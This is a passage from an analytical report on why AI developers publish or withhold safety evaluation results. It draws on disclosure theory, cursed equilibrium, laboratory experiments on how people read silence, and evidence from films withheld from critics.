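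The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the steps a model took to break into a system or the questions it answered about a pathogen. It is a weaker reason to withhold the score, which gives an attacker little help beyond showing which model to try. But leaving out the details makes the score harder for outsiders to check, so they will give it less weight.

Finally, publishing a result can give rivals useful information. Smith explains that whether this hurts the firm depends on how competitors react to its good news. If the news makes them produce less, the firm has another reason to disclose it, and unraveling follows. If it makes them produce more, disclosure has a downside. Rivals probably learn little they can use from a result showing that a model reliably refuses harmful requests, but they learn how capable the model is from a result showing that it can break into well-defended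 software.

Smith also describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which another party can harm the firm and is more likely to do so if the firm's news is good. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate results and withholds the best and the worst.

### When a warning tells a rival who is ahead

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders patch the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model in which a warning has two audiences. Defenders learn that they need to protect themselves, and competitors learn that the laboratory has built something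 that can find the flaws.

The model has two laboratories. The first has evaluated its own system and knows whether it found verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability. It also knows whether its research has reached an advanced stage and how much a warning would cost to prepare, including outside validation and removing sensitive details. If it has evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning proves that the danger is real and leads defenders to act, but contains no direct information about the laboratory's progress.

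The second laboratory is a rival that can keep to its planned schedule or accelerate its next investment. A warning gives the rival a reason to hold back, because a confirmed danger makes rushing riskier. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning is also evidence that the sender is ahead, and the rival gains more from catching up if the sender is ahead. The rival accelerates when it thinks the sender is likely enough to be advanced.

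Suppose that 60% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that a rival will accelerate if it believes the chance that the laboratory issuing a warning is advanced is above 40%. If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1, because the advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose. Either laboratory gains 1.4 from issuing a warning, mostly because the warning reduces the risk of an accident that would hurt it too. The cost of preparing the warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4.

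If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn whenever the preparation cost was below 1.4, which happens 35% of the time. A laboratory that warned would then have a 60% chance of being advanced, so the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, advanced laboratories would never warn, because they would lose 2 to gain 1.4. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, so the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

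The only stable outcome lies between these two. The rival accelerates with some probability a, at which exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories. An advanced laboratory warns with probability (1.4 − 2a)/4 and a less advanced one with probability (1.4 − a)/4, so

0.6·(1.4 − 2a) / [0.6·(1.4 − 2a) + 0.4·(1.4 − a)] = 0.4

This gives a = 0.5. Advanced laboratories then warn with probability 0.10 and less advanced ones with probability 0.225. Of 1,000 laboratories with a dangerous finding, 150 publish a warning, and the rival accelerates after 75 of those warnings. About 64% of the 850 silent laboratories are advanced, compared with 40% of the 150 that publish a warning. In this model, silence about a known danger is a sign of technical progress, and the outsiders who most need a warning are least likely to get one from the leading laboratories.

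Suppose a government responds by paying laboratories a subsidy of 0.28 for publishing warnings, which raises the return to 1.68. If the rival didn't change its behaviour, more laboratories of both kinds would warn, but the number of advanced ones doing so would grow faster. Warnings would then be a stronger sign of progress, so the rival accelerates more often, until the share of advanced senders is back at 40%. It now accelerates after 60% of warnings. The warning probabilities rise to 0.12 and 0.27, which increases the number of warnings from 150 to 180 and the number followed by acceleration from 75 to 108. An official who checked only the number of warnings and the mix of senders would see 20% more warnings from the same mix, and would miss the 44% increase in acceleration.

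The subsidy's effect on safety depends on how much the defenders' work helps. In Ding's numerical example, defensive action lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points and acceleration raises it by four, so warnings reduce the risk as long as the rival accelerates less than 75% of the time. Without a subsidy or other outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in Ding's model, because the sender shares the harm from any accident and would not warn if it expected the warning to make one more likely. A small subsidy can improve on this if the sender has little at stake, but a large one can make warnings harmful.

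Ding found that a confidential channel can help more than a larger reward. In one version of the example, laboratories can also report to a smaller group of defenders without the rival finding out, and the probability that a public warning leads to acceleration falls from about 61% to 8%. Both kinds of laboratory report more dangers, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

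These results assume that the rival can speed up but prefers not to without news. If it is already working as fast as it can, a warning harms the sender much less. They also assume that the rival can still overtake the sender, because news of an insurmountable lead would discourage it instead. Finally, Ding assumes that a warning reveals nothing directly about technical progress, but Anthropic published benchmark summaries with its announcement. OpenAI could have learned about the model from those figures without inferring anything from the decision to warn.

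The model has not yet been tested against data. OpenAI expanded its programme of restricted access to cybersecurity models a week after Anthropic's announcement, but it had started that programme in February, and Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI has also said that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is evidence that laboratories react to news of a rival's progress, but the rumours were not a safety warning. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential logs of all evaluations, which would reveal which laboratories had stayed silent. Researchers would also need competitors' earlier computing and release plans, to tell whether a warning had made competitors speed up or they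 had already planned to do so.

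## Buyers who do not treat silence as bad news

In Dye's and Verrecchia's analyses, buyers value silent developers' models correctly on average, but a naive buyer values them too highly. If enough buyers are naive, a developer can gain by hiding a bad result even when everyone knows that it ran the test and publishing would cost it nothing.

### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, proposed a way to measure this mistake. They started from the "winner's curse": people who bid for something of uncertain value often pay too much, because they overlook that they win only when the other bidders have less favourable information. Eyster and Rabin assume that people correctly predict how often others take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. The size of this error, χ, runs from 0 for someone who makes no error to 1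 for someone who sees no connection between what others know and what they do.

Their simplest example is a used car on sale for $1,000. Half of such cars are worthless. The other half are worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller, who knows which kind this one is. The seller will accept $1,000 only for a worthless car, so a rational buyer doesn't buy it. A fully cursed buyer thinks the seller is equally willing to sell either kind, values the car at $1,500 and buys it. A partly cursed buyer values it at $1,500 times χ, and buys it if χ is above two-thirds.

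A cursed buyer who sees no safety result makes the same kind of error. The buyer's estimate lies somewhere between the average for all models and the correct average for silent ones:

Estimate on silence = χ·50 + (1−χ)·(average x among silent developers)

Suppose all 1,000 developers in the running example have tested their models, buyers know this, publishing is free, and χ is 0.5. If only developers with results above 50 publish, the silent models average 25, and buyers value them halfway between 25 and 50, at 37.5. Developers with results between 37.5 and 50 now publish too. The silent models then average 18.75, and buyers value them at 34.4. After a few more rounds, the buyers' estimate settles at 33.3.

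At the threshold this estimate equals T, and the silent models average T/2, so

T = χ·50 + (1−χ)·T/2

which gives

T = 100·χ / (1+χ)

| Buyer naivety (χ) | Threshold and value of silence (T) | Share of developers silent | True average of silent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 33% | 16.7 |
| 0.75 | 42.9 | 43% | 21.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 50% | 25 |

When χ is 0.5, a third of developers stay silent, and buyers know this. None of the silent developers' models scores above 33.3, but buyers think each has a one-in-three chance of doing so. When χ is 1, buyers value every silent developer's model at 50, so all developers with below-average results hide them. Naivety alone never leads a developer to hide an above-average result.

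The threshold is 33.3 when χ is 0.5, as it was when q was 0.75 or c was 16.7, but here the buyers lose money. Their valuations averaged 50 across all developers in the earlier models, but average 55.6 when χ is 0.5 and 62.5 when χ is 1. Buyers pay the extra 5.6 or 12.5 for safety that the AI models don't have. Naivety is therefore a stronger reason for mandatory disclosure than uncertain testing or disclosure costs.

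The buyers need not all be equally naive. If half of them ignore silence and half interpret it correctly, their average estimate is the same as if every buyer had a χ of 0.5. A developer that cares about the average will choose the same threshold in both cases.

Naivety also adds to the effect of a disclosure cost. When both are present, the threshold is (100χ + 2c)/(1+χ). With c = 10 and χ = 0.5, it is 46.7, compared with 20 for the cost alone and 33.3 for naivety alone.

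Eyster and Rabin analyzed a mirror image of this example, in which politicians will not lie to voters but can stay silent about embarrassing facts in their past. They acknowledge that it falls outside their formal definition, which requires that a person's options not depend on what that person knows. Disclosure breaks this requirement, since a developer with a result of 30 cannot publish a 90. Eyster and Rabin therefore added the assumption that the audience believes whatever the sender reveals.

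### Early evidence from auctions

Eyster and Rabin tested this prediction on data from the 1989 auction experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, in which the objects for sale were worth between 1 and 125 cents. Sellers concealed the value of 85 of the 240 objects, so unraveling was incomplete. Buyers overpaid for those 85, which were worth 31 cents on average and sold for an average of 39. Buyers overpaid by less among people who had played more than ten rounds, where concealed objects were worth 23 cents and sold for 27.

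Some of this overpayment may reflect a general tendency to overbid in auctions. Eyster and Rabin found that about half the bidders behaved as if χ were close to 1, while the rest bid more than even full naivety could explain. They also examined experiments on other kinds of auction, trade and voting. With one exception, every value of χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than full rationality.

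### A direct test of how people interpret silence

The experiment by Jin and colleagues, published in its final form in 2021, used a guessing game rather than an auction. Its main sessions had 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. They played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs that changed each round. In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers knew that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report.

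The receiver earned 110 − 20·d^1.4 points, where d was the distance between the guess and the secret number. The sender's earnings followed the same formula, except that d was the distance between the guess and 5. Whatever the secret number was, the sender therefore lost 29 points if the receiver guessed 1, earned 17 if the receiver guessed 2, and earned 110 if the receiver guessed 5. In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

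Senders reported about 95% of the 4s and 5s and 81% of the 3s, but only 45% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. Hiding a 2 was more profitable than reporting it, because receivers who saw a blank message guessed too high. In the sessions without feedback, the hidden numbers averaged less than 1.8, while receivers' guesses averaged more than 2.2.

Jin and colleagues ran three versions of the game. In the first, players kept the same role throughout and got no feedback after each round. In the second, they also got no feedback, but the computer assigned roles again each round, so nearly everyone soon had experience of hiding numbers. In the third, roles changed and both players learned after every round the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, what the receiver had guessed and their own earnings.

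The last two columns of the table show the values of χ calculated from the guesses using Eyster and Rabin's formula with a prior mean of 3.

| Version | Share of 2s reported | Average hidden number | Average guess after silence | χ, all 45 rounds | χ, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 42% | 1.73 | 2.24 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 43% | 1.80 | 2.28 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
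| Feedback, changing roles | 50% | 1.68 | 1.90 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

These values are rough, partly because nobody could guess below 1, so careless answers push the average up, but the effect of feedback is clear. With feedback, receivers had almost stopped overestimating hidden numbers by the last 15 rounds. In the final five rounds before the next task, senders reported every 3 and two-thirds of the 2s. Without feedback, behaviour never reached the unraveling outcome, and experience in both roles made little difference. Many people who hid low numbers skilfully as senders still guessed too high as receivers when the sender stayed silent.

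In the running example, a χ of 0.4 would put the threshold at 28.6. Jin and colleagues caution against assuming the effect would be the same size in real markets, where many other things influence buyers and sellers.

### Where receivers went wrong

After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked participants how often senders had reported each number. Receivers knew senders had hidden nearly all the 1s, but they underestimated how often senders had reported 2s and 3s. In the version with fixed roles, they thought senders had reported 27% of the 2s, but the true figure was 42%. They therefore overestimated how many 2s and 3s senders had hidden, and their guesses largely followed from that belief. Senders judged receivers' guesses accurately on average. In the same version, they thought receivers guessed 2.27 after silence, and the true average was 2.24.

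Unlike Eyster and Rabin's cursed players, who know how often others stay silent, these receivers thought silence was more common than it was. The effect on the estimate is the same, because both kinds of receiver overestimate how many good results are hidden. In a VoxEU article about an earlier version of the study, Jin, Luca and Martin reported that some people had trouble predicting when senders would stay silent and also had trouble working out what silence implied.

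Feedback corrected receivers' guesses but not their beliefs about how often senders reported. Receivers who were told the secret number after every round still thought that senders had reported only 32% of the 2s, when they had reported 50%. Receivers who guessed too high guessed lower the next time. They may have learned that a lower guess earns more without understanding why, in which case the lesson might not carry over to a different product.

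Telling players how senders behaved overall did not improve their guesses. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed players in the second and third versions how many times senders had reported and hidden each number, which was enough to calculate the average hidden number exactly. In five further rounds, guesses after silence rose slightly, from 2.13 to 2.17 without feedback and from 1.43 to 1.61 with it, but neither change was statistically significant. The VoxEU article had recommended this kind of information as a realistic way to educate consumers, but these later results do not support that.

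Higher stakes made no clear difference either. When receivers could earn ten times as much for one more guess, they lost an average of 9% of the best possible payoff by guessing badly, compared with 10.5% before.

Further sessions at New York University, with 212 participants and no feedback, produced almost the same overestimate as the matching Harvard sessions (0.45 compared with 0.48). Jin and colleagues used some of these sessions to check other explanations. Caution about large losses could explain only a little of the overestimate, because by their calculation even a substantial dislike of risk would raise the best guess only from 1.62 to 1.67. Kindness to the sender also seems an unlikely explanation. When 26 participants repeated an earlier guess with no sender to benefit, their guesses rose slightly instead of falling, though with so few people this result is only suggestive.

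### Reporting one result and hiding another

When a system card gives results for some risks and leaves out others, a reader might find the gaps suspicious. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played a version of Jin and colleagues' game without feedback, and the results were very similar, with receivers guessing 2.25 on average after silence. For the other half, the computer drew two secret numbers. The sender could report both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each number. If the screen showed a 4 beside "No Message", the receiver had good reason to suspect that the other number was low.

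Senders expected receivers to notice, and to guess lower for a hidden number when the sender had reported the other one (1.75) than when the sender had reported nothing (1.97). So they disclosed more bad news, reporting 33.4% of the 1s and 2s, up from 16.5%. They still reported just one of the two numbers in more than a third of rounds, and in 87% of those cases the number they hid was lower than or equal to the one they reported.

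If anything, receivers became less sceptical. Their average guess for a hidden number rose to 2.58, although the hidden numbers averaged only about 1.9. The same formula as before gives a χ of about 0.4 with one number and 0.6 with two.

If AI buyers behave the same way, a card that reports good safety results on hacking but nothing on biological weapons may lead them to overestimate the model's biological safety. The experiment also suggests that some developers may publish more than they need to, because they expect readers to be suspicious of silence, and most aren't. This extra disclosure might not last if developers found out how readers really react.

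Farina and Leccese review other experiments on disclosure, most of which also find that people withhold bad news. In one of them, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann had a computer play the receiver, so nobody could misread silence, and unraveling was still incomplete. Naive buyers therefore cannot be the only reason for silence. Some senders apparently fail to work out that they would gain by speaking, which is plausible for students but less so for a large AI developer with lawyers and a communications department.

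In another experiment, by Sheth, receivers chose between two competing senders. Senders hid much less than when they had no competitor. They expected receivers to deal more often with a sender who disclosed, but not to become more sceptical about hidden numbers. Competition could therefore push AI developers to disclose even if buyers draw no conclusion from silence, as long as buyers prefer a model with a published result to one without.

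### Choosing among AI systems of unknown quality

Erlei and colleagues' simulated market is closer to the real AI market. Its 330 participants judged whether skin lesions were cancerous, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. In each of 30 rounds, they could decide for themselves or leave it to one of the ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants earned money for each correct answer, their own or an AI system's, and learned after each round whether the answer was correct.

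The study had six main groups of 50 people, in a 3 × 2 design. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants saw either no information about them or an accuracy score for each. A third of the bad systems also scored well, so the score was only a partial guide. A seventh group of 30 people served as a benchmark. They faced nine bad systems but saw enough information to identify the good one with certainty.

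Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. A system picked at random would be right 67.5% of the time if three of the ten were bad, 45% if six were, and 22.5% if nine were. Participants without any information should therefore have used the systems nearly always when bad ones were rare and almost never when they were common. They did use the systems less when more were bad, but they adjusted far too little, so they used them too rarely when three were bad and too often when nine were.

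This is because participants misjudged how many systems were bad. They overestimated the number when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve significantly over time, even though the feedback was quite informative. A good system was six times as likely as a bad one to give a correct answer.

The accuracy scores helped people avoid bad systems but did not change how often they used AI. Participants earned significantly more with the scores when three or six systems were bad. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to be reliable.

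Even in the group with full information, participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to AI, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by always using it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident in their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI regardless of its accuracy. Proof of quality may therefore win developers fewer customers than the theory assumes, which would make publishing it less attractive.

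The researchers, not sellers, decided what each group in this study would see, so a missing score gave no information about the system. The study therefore tests how well people judge the general quality of AI systems, not whether they treat silence as bad news. Judging general quality still matters when a developer is silent, because a buyer who is wrong about how common unsafe models are will misjudge that developer's model even if they reason perfectly about disclosure. But a χ for AI buyers cannot be calculated from these data.

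### Whether AI buyers get useful feedback

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, receivers became properly sceptical only if they learned the hidden number seconds after each guess. Many were insufficiently sceptical "in the absence of repeated feedback", according to the published abstract. Jin and colleagues expected voluntary disclosure to work better for qualities that customers can observe after each purchase, such as the crunchiness of a cereal, than for the fat content of a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen.

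AI models have qualities of both kinds. A programmer soon finds out whether a model writes working code, but dangerous behaviour is much harder to discover through use. Suppose an unsafe model does something seriously harmful in one conversation in 100,000, and a safer one in one conversation in a million. A company that has 10,000 conversations in a year has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure with the unsafe model and a 99% chance with the safer one. A year without incident is therefore almost no evidence of which model the company bought.

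Buyers may never learn of other harms. If a stranger uses a model to plan an attack, the model's ordinary customers will not see it happen, and investigators may not discover which model the attacker used. Harm can also come long after the purchase, when the developer has already replaced the model. The buyer then has to connect the harm to a test result that was missing from an old system card, which is much harder than learning from a secret number on a screen.

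Buyers may not even notice that a result is missing. Participants in the laboratory saw a blank space and knew what belonged there, but the reader of a long system card has to know which tests a developer could have reported. Cohen and Li (2022) modified cursed equilibrium to describe people who draw conclusions from events they observe but neglect information from hypothetical ones. Such a buyer might react to a line that reads "biological weapons: not reported", but not to a card that never mentions biological weapons. A standard list of tests with visible gaps could help these buyers. Farina and Leccese's results give some reason to doubt this, because receivers in their experiment saw the gap right next to a disclosed number and were no more sceptical.

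Outside testers could give buyers feedback closer to the kind that worked. If they tested a model soon after its developer had stayed silent about a risk and published the score, buyers would learn what that silence had concealed. Buyers would probably need to see this happen many times. In the VoxEU article, Jin, Luca and Martin considered it too expensive in most markets to tell every customer the quality of what they had bought. It may be cheaper for AI, because one test applies to everyone who uses the same version of a model, while a health inspector has to visit each restaurant. An index that only records which developers publish results resembles the general information that failed to change behaviour in the laboratory, but is even less informative, because it does not reveal the silent developers' results.

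### Professional buyers

Companies and governments have more reason than students to examine a missing result carefully, and more ways to do it. They can employ specialists, compare several developers and ask for the result before signing a contract. Refusing a direct request is a much clearer signal than leaving a line out of a system card. If a company's purchasing form counts a missing result as a failed test, its staff can also respond correctly without having to work out what the silence means.

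There seems to be no direct evidence yet on how professional buyers interpret missing AI safety results, and evidence from other markets is only somewhat reassuring. Eyster and Rabin cite a study of oil and gas leases by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, in which 13 of 18 firms would have made more profit by reducing all their bids by a constant factor. These were large companies that bid often and had a great deal of money at stake, yet they seem to have given too little weight to what their rivals' lower bids implied. Consumers make comparable mistakes, for example about films that studios withhold from critics.

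The effect of sceptical professionals depends on their share of a developer's revenue. If they account for 80% and the remaining buyers are fully naive, χ is in effect 0.2 and the threshold is 16.7. If they account for 20%, the threshold is 44.4. Developers that sell mainly to companies may therefore have more reason to publish than those that sell mainly to consumers.

Consumers would lose this protection if developers showed their results to large customers in private. The sceptical buyers would then know the results, and only the naive ones would still have to interpret the public silence. If consumers were fully naive, the threshold for publishing would rise to 50, however careful the professionals were.

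### AI agents as buyers

People may increasingly let AI agents choose products for them, including which model to use for a task. An agent can read a two-hundred-page system card in full and compare it with a list of standard tests. Its user or developer could also instruct it to assume the worst about anything the card leaves out. It is unclear whether agents do this without instructions.

The nearest evidence comes from a different problem. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) measured how much language-model agents acting for a seller disclosed when given different evidence about the security of the system they were running on. Their average disclosure score was 0.303 at baseline, 0.445 when the prompt merely claimed that the exchange was confidential, and 0.091 when the agents saw that a technical security check had failed.

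The agents responded strongly to bad evidence, but they treated the baseline case as much less alarming than a failed check and were willing to rely on an unverified claim. A shopping agent with the same habits would be a naive buyer: it would avoid a model with a published bad result, think only a little less of one with no result, and give too much credit to a developer's unsupported assurance that its model is safe. But the comparison is loose, because nobody in the baseline case had chosen to withhold a security check, so the agents had less reason to be suspicious than the customer of a silent developer. A better test would give shopping agents a set of system cards, remove the worst results from some of them, tell the agents that the developers had chosen what to leave out, and measure how far their ratings fell.

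## How to tell the three explanations apart

Uncertain testing, disclosure costs and naive buyers can all produce the same pattern of publication. In the running example, the threshold is 33.3 with uncertain testing (q = 0.75), disclosure costs (c = 16.7) or naive buyers (χ = 0.5). In each case, a developer that has tested its model publishes a result of 40 and hides a result of 30. Someone who reads only the published results cannot tell which explanation is right, but the explanations differ in which models are silent and what buyers think of them.

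| | Uncertain testing (q = 0.75) | Disclosure cost (c = 16.7) | Naive buyers (χ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all developers silent | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| True average of silent models | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Buyers' estimate of silent models | 33.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Share of silent models above 33.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

### What outsiders could measure

Suppose outside researchers tested every model whose developer had stayed silent. If a third of these models scored above 33.3, uncertain testing would be the likely explanation, because developers that knew of such good results would have published them. If none did, the researchers would have to find out what buyers had thought of the models to tell the other two explanations apart. With a disclosure cost, buyers value the worst model with a published result at 33.3 and a model without one at 16.7. The gap equals the disclosure cost,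 c, because a developer at the threshold loses as much from the lower valuation as it saves by staying silent. With naive buyers there is no such gap, but the models without published results are worse than buyers expected.

For companies, share prices show what investors think. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models cautious investors who have some information of their own. When disclosure is costly, these investors know that a silent manager has bad news but not how bad, so they fear further losses and pay less for the shares than they are worth on average. When the manager may have no news, the company could turn out to be much better than its price suggests, so betting against it is risky and its shares can sell for more than they are worth.

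Banerjee and colleagues also found a difference that outsiders could observe without share prices. As investors' own information improves, managers disclose less if the obstacle is a cost, but can disclose more if the obstacle is investors' doubt about whether managers have news. In the running example, if outsiders discover the true scores of half the silent models, a developer facing a cost of 16.7 has less reason to disclose, and the threshold for disclosure rises from 33.3 to 66.7. A fall in voluntary publication after outside testing expands would therefore suggest that costs are the obstacle.

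### How developers would react to a change

Researchers could also watch what developers do when conditions change. The table shows the new threshold after each change, starting from 33.3.

| Change | Uncertain testing | Disclosure cost | Naive buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers get proof of which developers ran the test | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| The cost of publishing halves | 33.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Buyers become more sceptical (χ halves) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20 |

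Scepticism makes no difference in the first two columns because buyers there already interpret silence correctly. If they instead assumed the worst about every silent developer, all tested developers would publish, but buyers would undervalue the untested models.

In practice, proof that a developer ran a test may reach only some buyers. Dye (1998), in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, studied investors who may or may not discover that a firm has information, and found that the threshold falls as the chance of discovery rises. Ebert and Schneider (2017), in *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed*, describe two opposing effects. Suppose half the buyers find out whenever a developer has run the test. They value a silent developer's model at only 13.2 if they know it has been tested. The other buyers raise their estimate from 33.3 to 39.6, because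 developers now hide fewer results, so a silent developer is more likely not to have tested. The first effect is stronger, so the threshold falls, but only to 26.4. If 90% of buyers find out, it falls to 8.9.

The result reverses if buyers who discover the test also learn the score. A developer whose hidden result leaks then gets the same valuation as if it had published, so it loses nothing by trying to hide it. If half of all hidden results leak, the threshold for publishing rises from 33.3 to 38.7. Buyers still see more of the test results, 81% instead of 67%. But developers will publish less if they expect scores to leak, and more if they expect outsiders to learn only that a test took place.

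### The most silence that doubt and naivety can explain

If publishing is free, uncertain testing and buyer naivety do not lead a developer to hide an above-average result, either separately or together. The true average of the silent group is at most 50, and a naive buyer's estimate lies between that average and 50. A developer with a result of 51 therefore gets 51 by publishing and at most 50 by staying silent.

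So if more than half of the developers that have run a test stay silent, uncertain testing and naive buyers cannot fully explain it, even together. Publishing must also be costly relative to what buyers will pay for safety. This effective cost is c/v, where c is the cost of publishing and v is the value to the developer of one point of perceived safety. If 90% of tested developers are silent, the threshold is 90 and buyers' estimate of silent models lies between 45 and 50. The effective cost is the difference between the threshold and that estimate, which is 40 to 45 points. Even a small publishing cost, such as 4 points, is enough if v is only 0.1.

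This limit applies only to developers that have run the test. If 90% of all developers are silent, uncertain testing alone could explain their silence, provided that only 19% have run the test.

The figure of one half also assumes that quality is evenly spread. If four in five models score 10 and the rest score 90, the average is 26, and 80% of tested developers might hide their below-average results. Buyers may also be wrong about the average, as participants in Erlei and colleagues' simulated market were when most of the AI systems were bad. If buyers are fully naive and think the average model scores 70, developers will hide results up to 70. Finally, the limit assumes that buyers agree on what counts as a good result. A developer whose customers dislike refusals may hide a high refusal rate that a regulator would welcome.

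### When several causes are present

Several causes can operate at once. A tested developer then publishes if its result exceeds buyers' estimate of silent models by more than c, so the threshold satisfies

T − c = χ·50 + (1−χ)·(average x among silent developers)

The silent group again includes both untested developers and those hiding a result. If 90% of developers have tested, publishing costs 5 points and χ is 0.2, the threshold is 35.3, higher than any one of these factors produces alone.

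| Cause | Threshold with only this cause | Threshold if only this cause disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain testing (q = 0.9) | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Disclosure cost (c = 5) | 10.0 | 29.5 |
| Naive buyers (χ = 0.2) | 16.7 | 29.4 |

When all three causes are present, 42% of developers are silent. Removing any one of them leaves most of the hidden results hidden. Proof of testing has the largest effect, but a quarter of developers still hide their results. A disappointing reform may therefore have addressed a real cause while others remained.

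### Films that critics do not see in advance

The film industry comes close to isolating the effect of naive buyers. Studios usually show a film to critics before its release so that reviews appear by opening day, but they sometimes withhold it from critics. *To Review or Not to Review* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) measured how withholding a film affects its revenue. In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), the same researchers estimated how naive audiences are.

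Uncertain testing probably doesn't explain why studios withhold films from critics, because studios almost always try a film out on test audiences. A disclosure cost probably doesn't explain it either. According to an earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review*, showing a film to critics costs thousands of dollars, while the median film in its sample cost $35 million to make. Bad reviews may cost a studio much more, but that loss comes from changing buyers' opinion of the film, so it is not part of the disclosure cost c. Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012) quotes a publicity veteran saying that a studio withholds a film when it has decided that critics will not like it. Studios make this decision after they have signed contracts with distributors and cinemas.

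The sample covers all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them. Critics reviewed these a few days late and gave them an average score of 30 out of 100, compared with 47 for the whole sample. No withheld film scored above 67.

Brown and colleagues compared the revenue of withheld and reviewed films, using complete data for 1,303 films and adjusting for quality, budget, advertising, number of cinemas, stars, genre and release date. Withheld films earned 10–30% more. If audiences had interpreted silence correctly, withheld films would on average have earned no more than reviewed films of the same quality. When the 2013 paper compared withheld films only with reviewed ones that studios had been about as likely to withhold, the difference was 35–55%.

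Audiences were also disappointed, rating withheld films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than reviewed films of comparable quality. The extra revenue was smaller abroad, where films often opened after the American reviews had appeared. The earlier version found no extra revenue in Britain or Mexico, or from video rentals. We would expect these results if American audiences had overestimated the films.

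### How naive the audiences were

Brown and colleagues estimated naivety with a "cognitive hierarchy" model, in which people differ in how many steps of the unraveling argument they follow. They measured quality by a film's percentile rank among critics' scores, which runs evenly from 0 to 100 like x in the running example. A viewer who follows no steps sees nothing suspicious in a missing review and expects a quality of 50. A viewer who follows one step realizes that if others expect 50, studios will withhold every film below 50, and so expects 25. Each further step lowers the estimate again.

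The last column of the table converts the results into χ with Eyster and Rabin's formula.

| Period | Films withheld | Average quality of withheld films | Audience's estimate | Extra opening-weekend revenue | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 6% | 13.5 | 25.3 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 2006–2009 | 18% | 24.5 | 50 | 35% | 1 |

These estimates of naivety are rough. In the first period, the extra revenue was not statistically significant, and the standard error of the average number of steps was six times the estimate. In the second period, the model fitted best if nobody took any steps, which is unusual even in laboratory experiments. The earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review* estimated χ directly from 856 films and got 0.92. But that value implied 33% more revenue for withheld films, about twice what the paper's regressions had found.

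The cognitive hierarchy model fits the data only slightly better overall than a model in which audiences assume that every film withheld from critics is as bad as possible. But the pessimistic model predicts that withheld films earn 7.5–10% less than they would have if critics had seen them, and they actually earned more.

### Objections to the film evidence

Brown and colleagues warn that they cannot prove that withholding a film caused the extra revenue. Studios may choose to withhold films that have some other advantage, such as a trailer that makes a terrible film look good. A studio with such a trailer should advertise heavily, but withheld films with unusually large advertising budgets did worse. Critics might also mark down withheld films out of annoyance, making them look worse than they were, but the extra revenue was about the same when the researchers measured quality by audience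 ratings instead.

Genre might matter too. In the earlier version's sample, comedies and horror or suspense films made up 80% of withheld films but 54% of all films, and their fans may care less about reviews. But withheld films earned more in every genre except animation, where the result depended on a single film.

Many viewers may not have noticed that there were no reviews. The earlier version argues that such viewers would also misjudge reviewed films and be pleasantly surprised by good ones, but the ratings do not show this pattern. This argument does not rule out viewers who usually see reviews but never think about why one is missing.

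If χ was close to 1 and showing a film to critics cost almost nothing, studios should have withheld every film of below-average quality, or about half of all films. Even in the later period, they withheld only 18%. The earlier version found the same mismatch, estimating χ at 0.92 from ticket sales but at zero from studios' decisions. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios first overestimated how sceptical audiences were and then learned from the success of withheld films. Studios may also have been too optimistic about their own films. Either way, how often sellers stay silent doesn't show how naive buyers are.

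### Evidence from other markets

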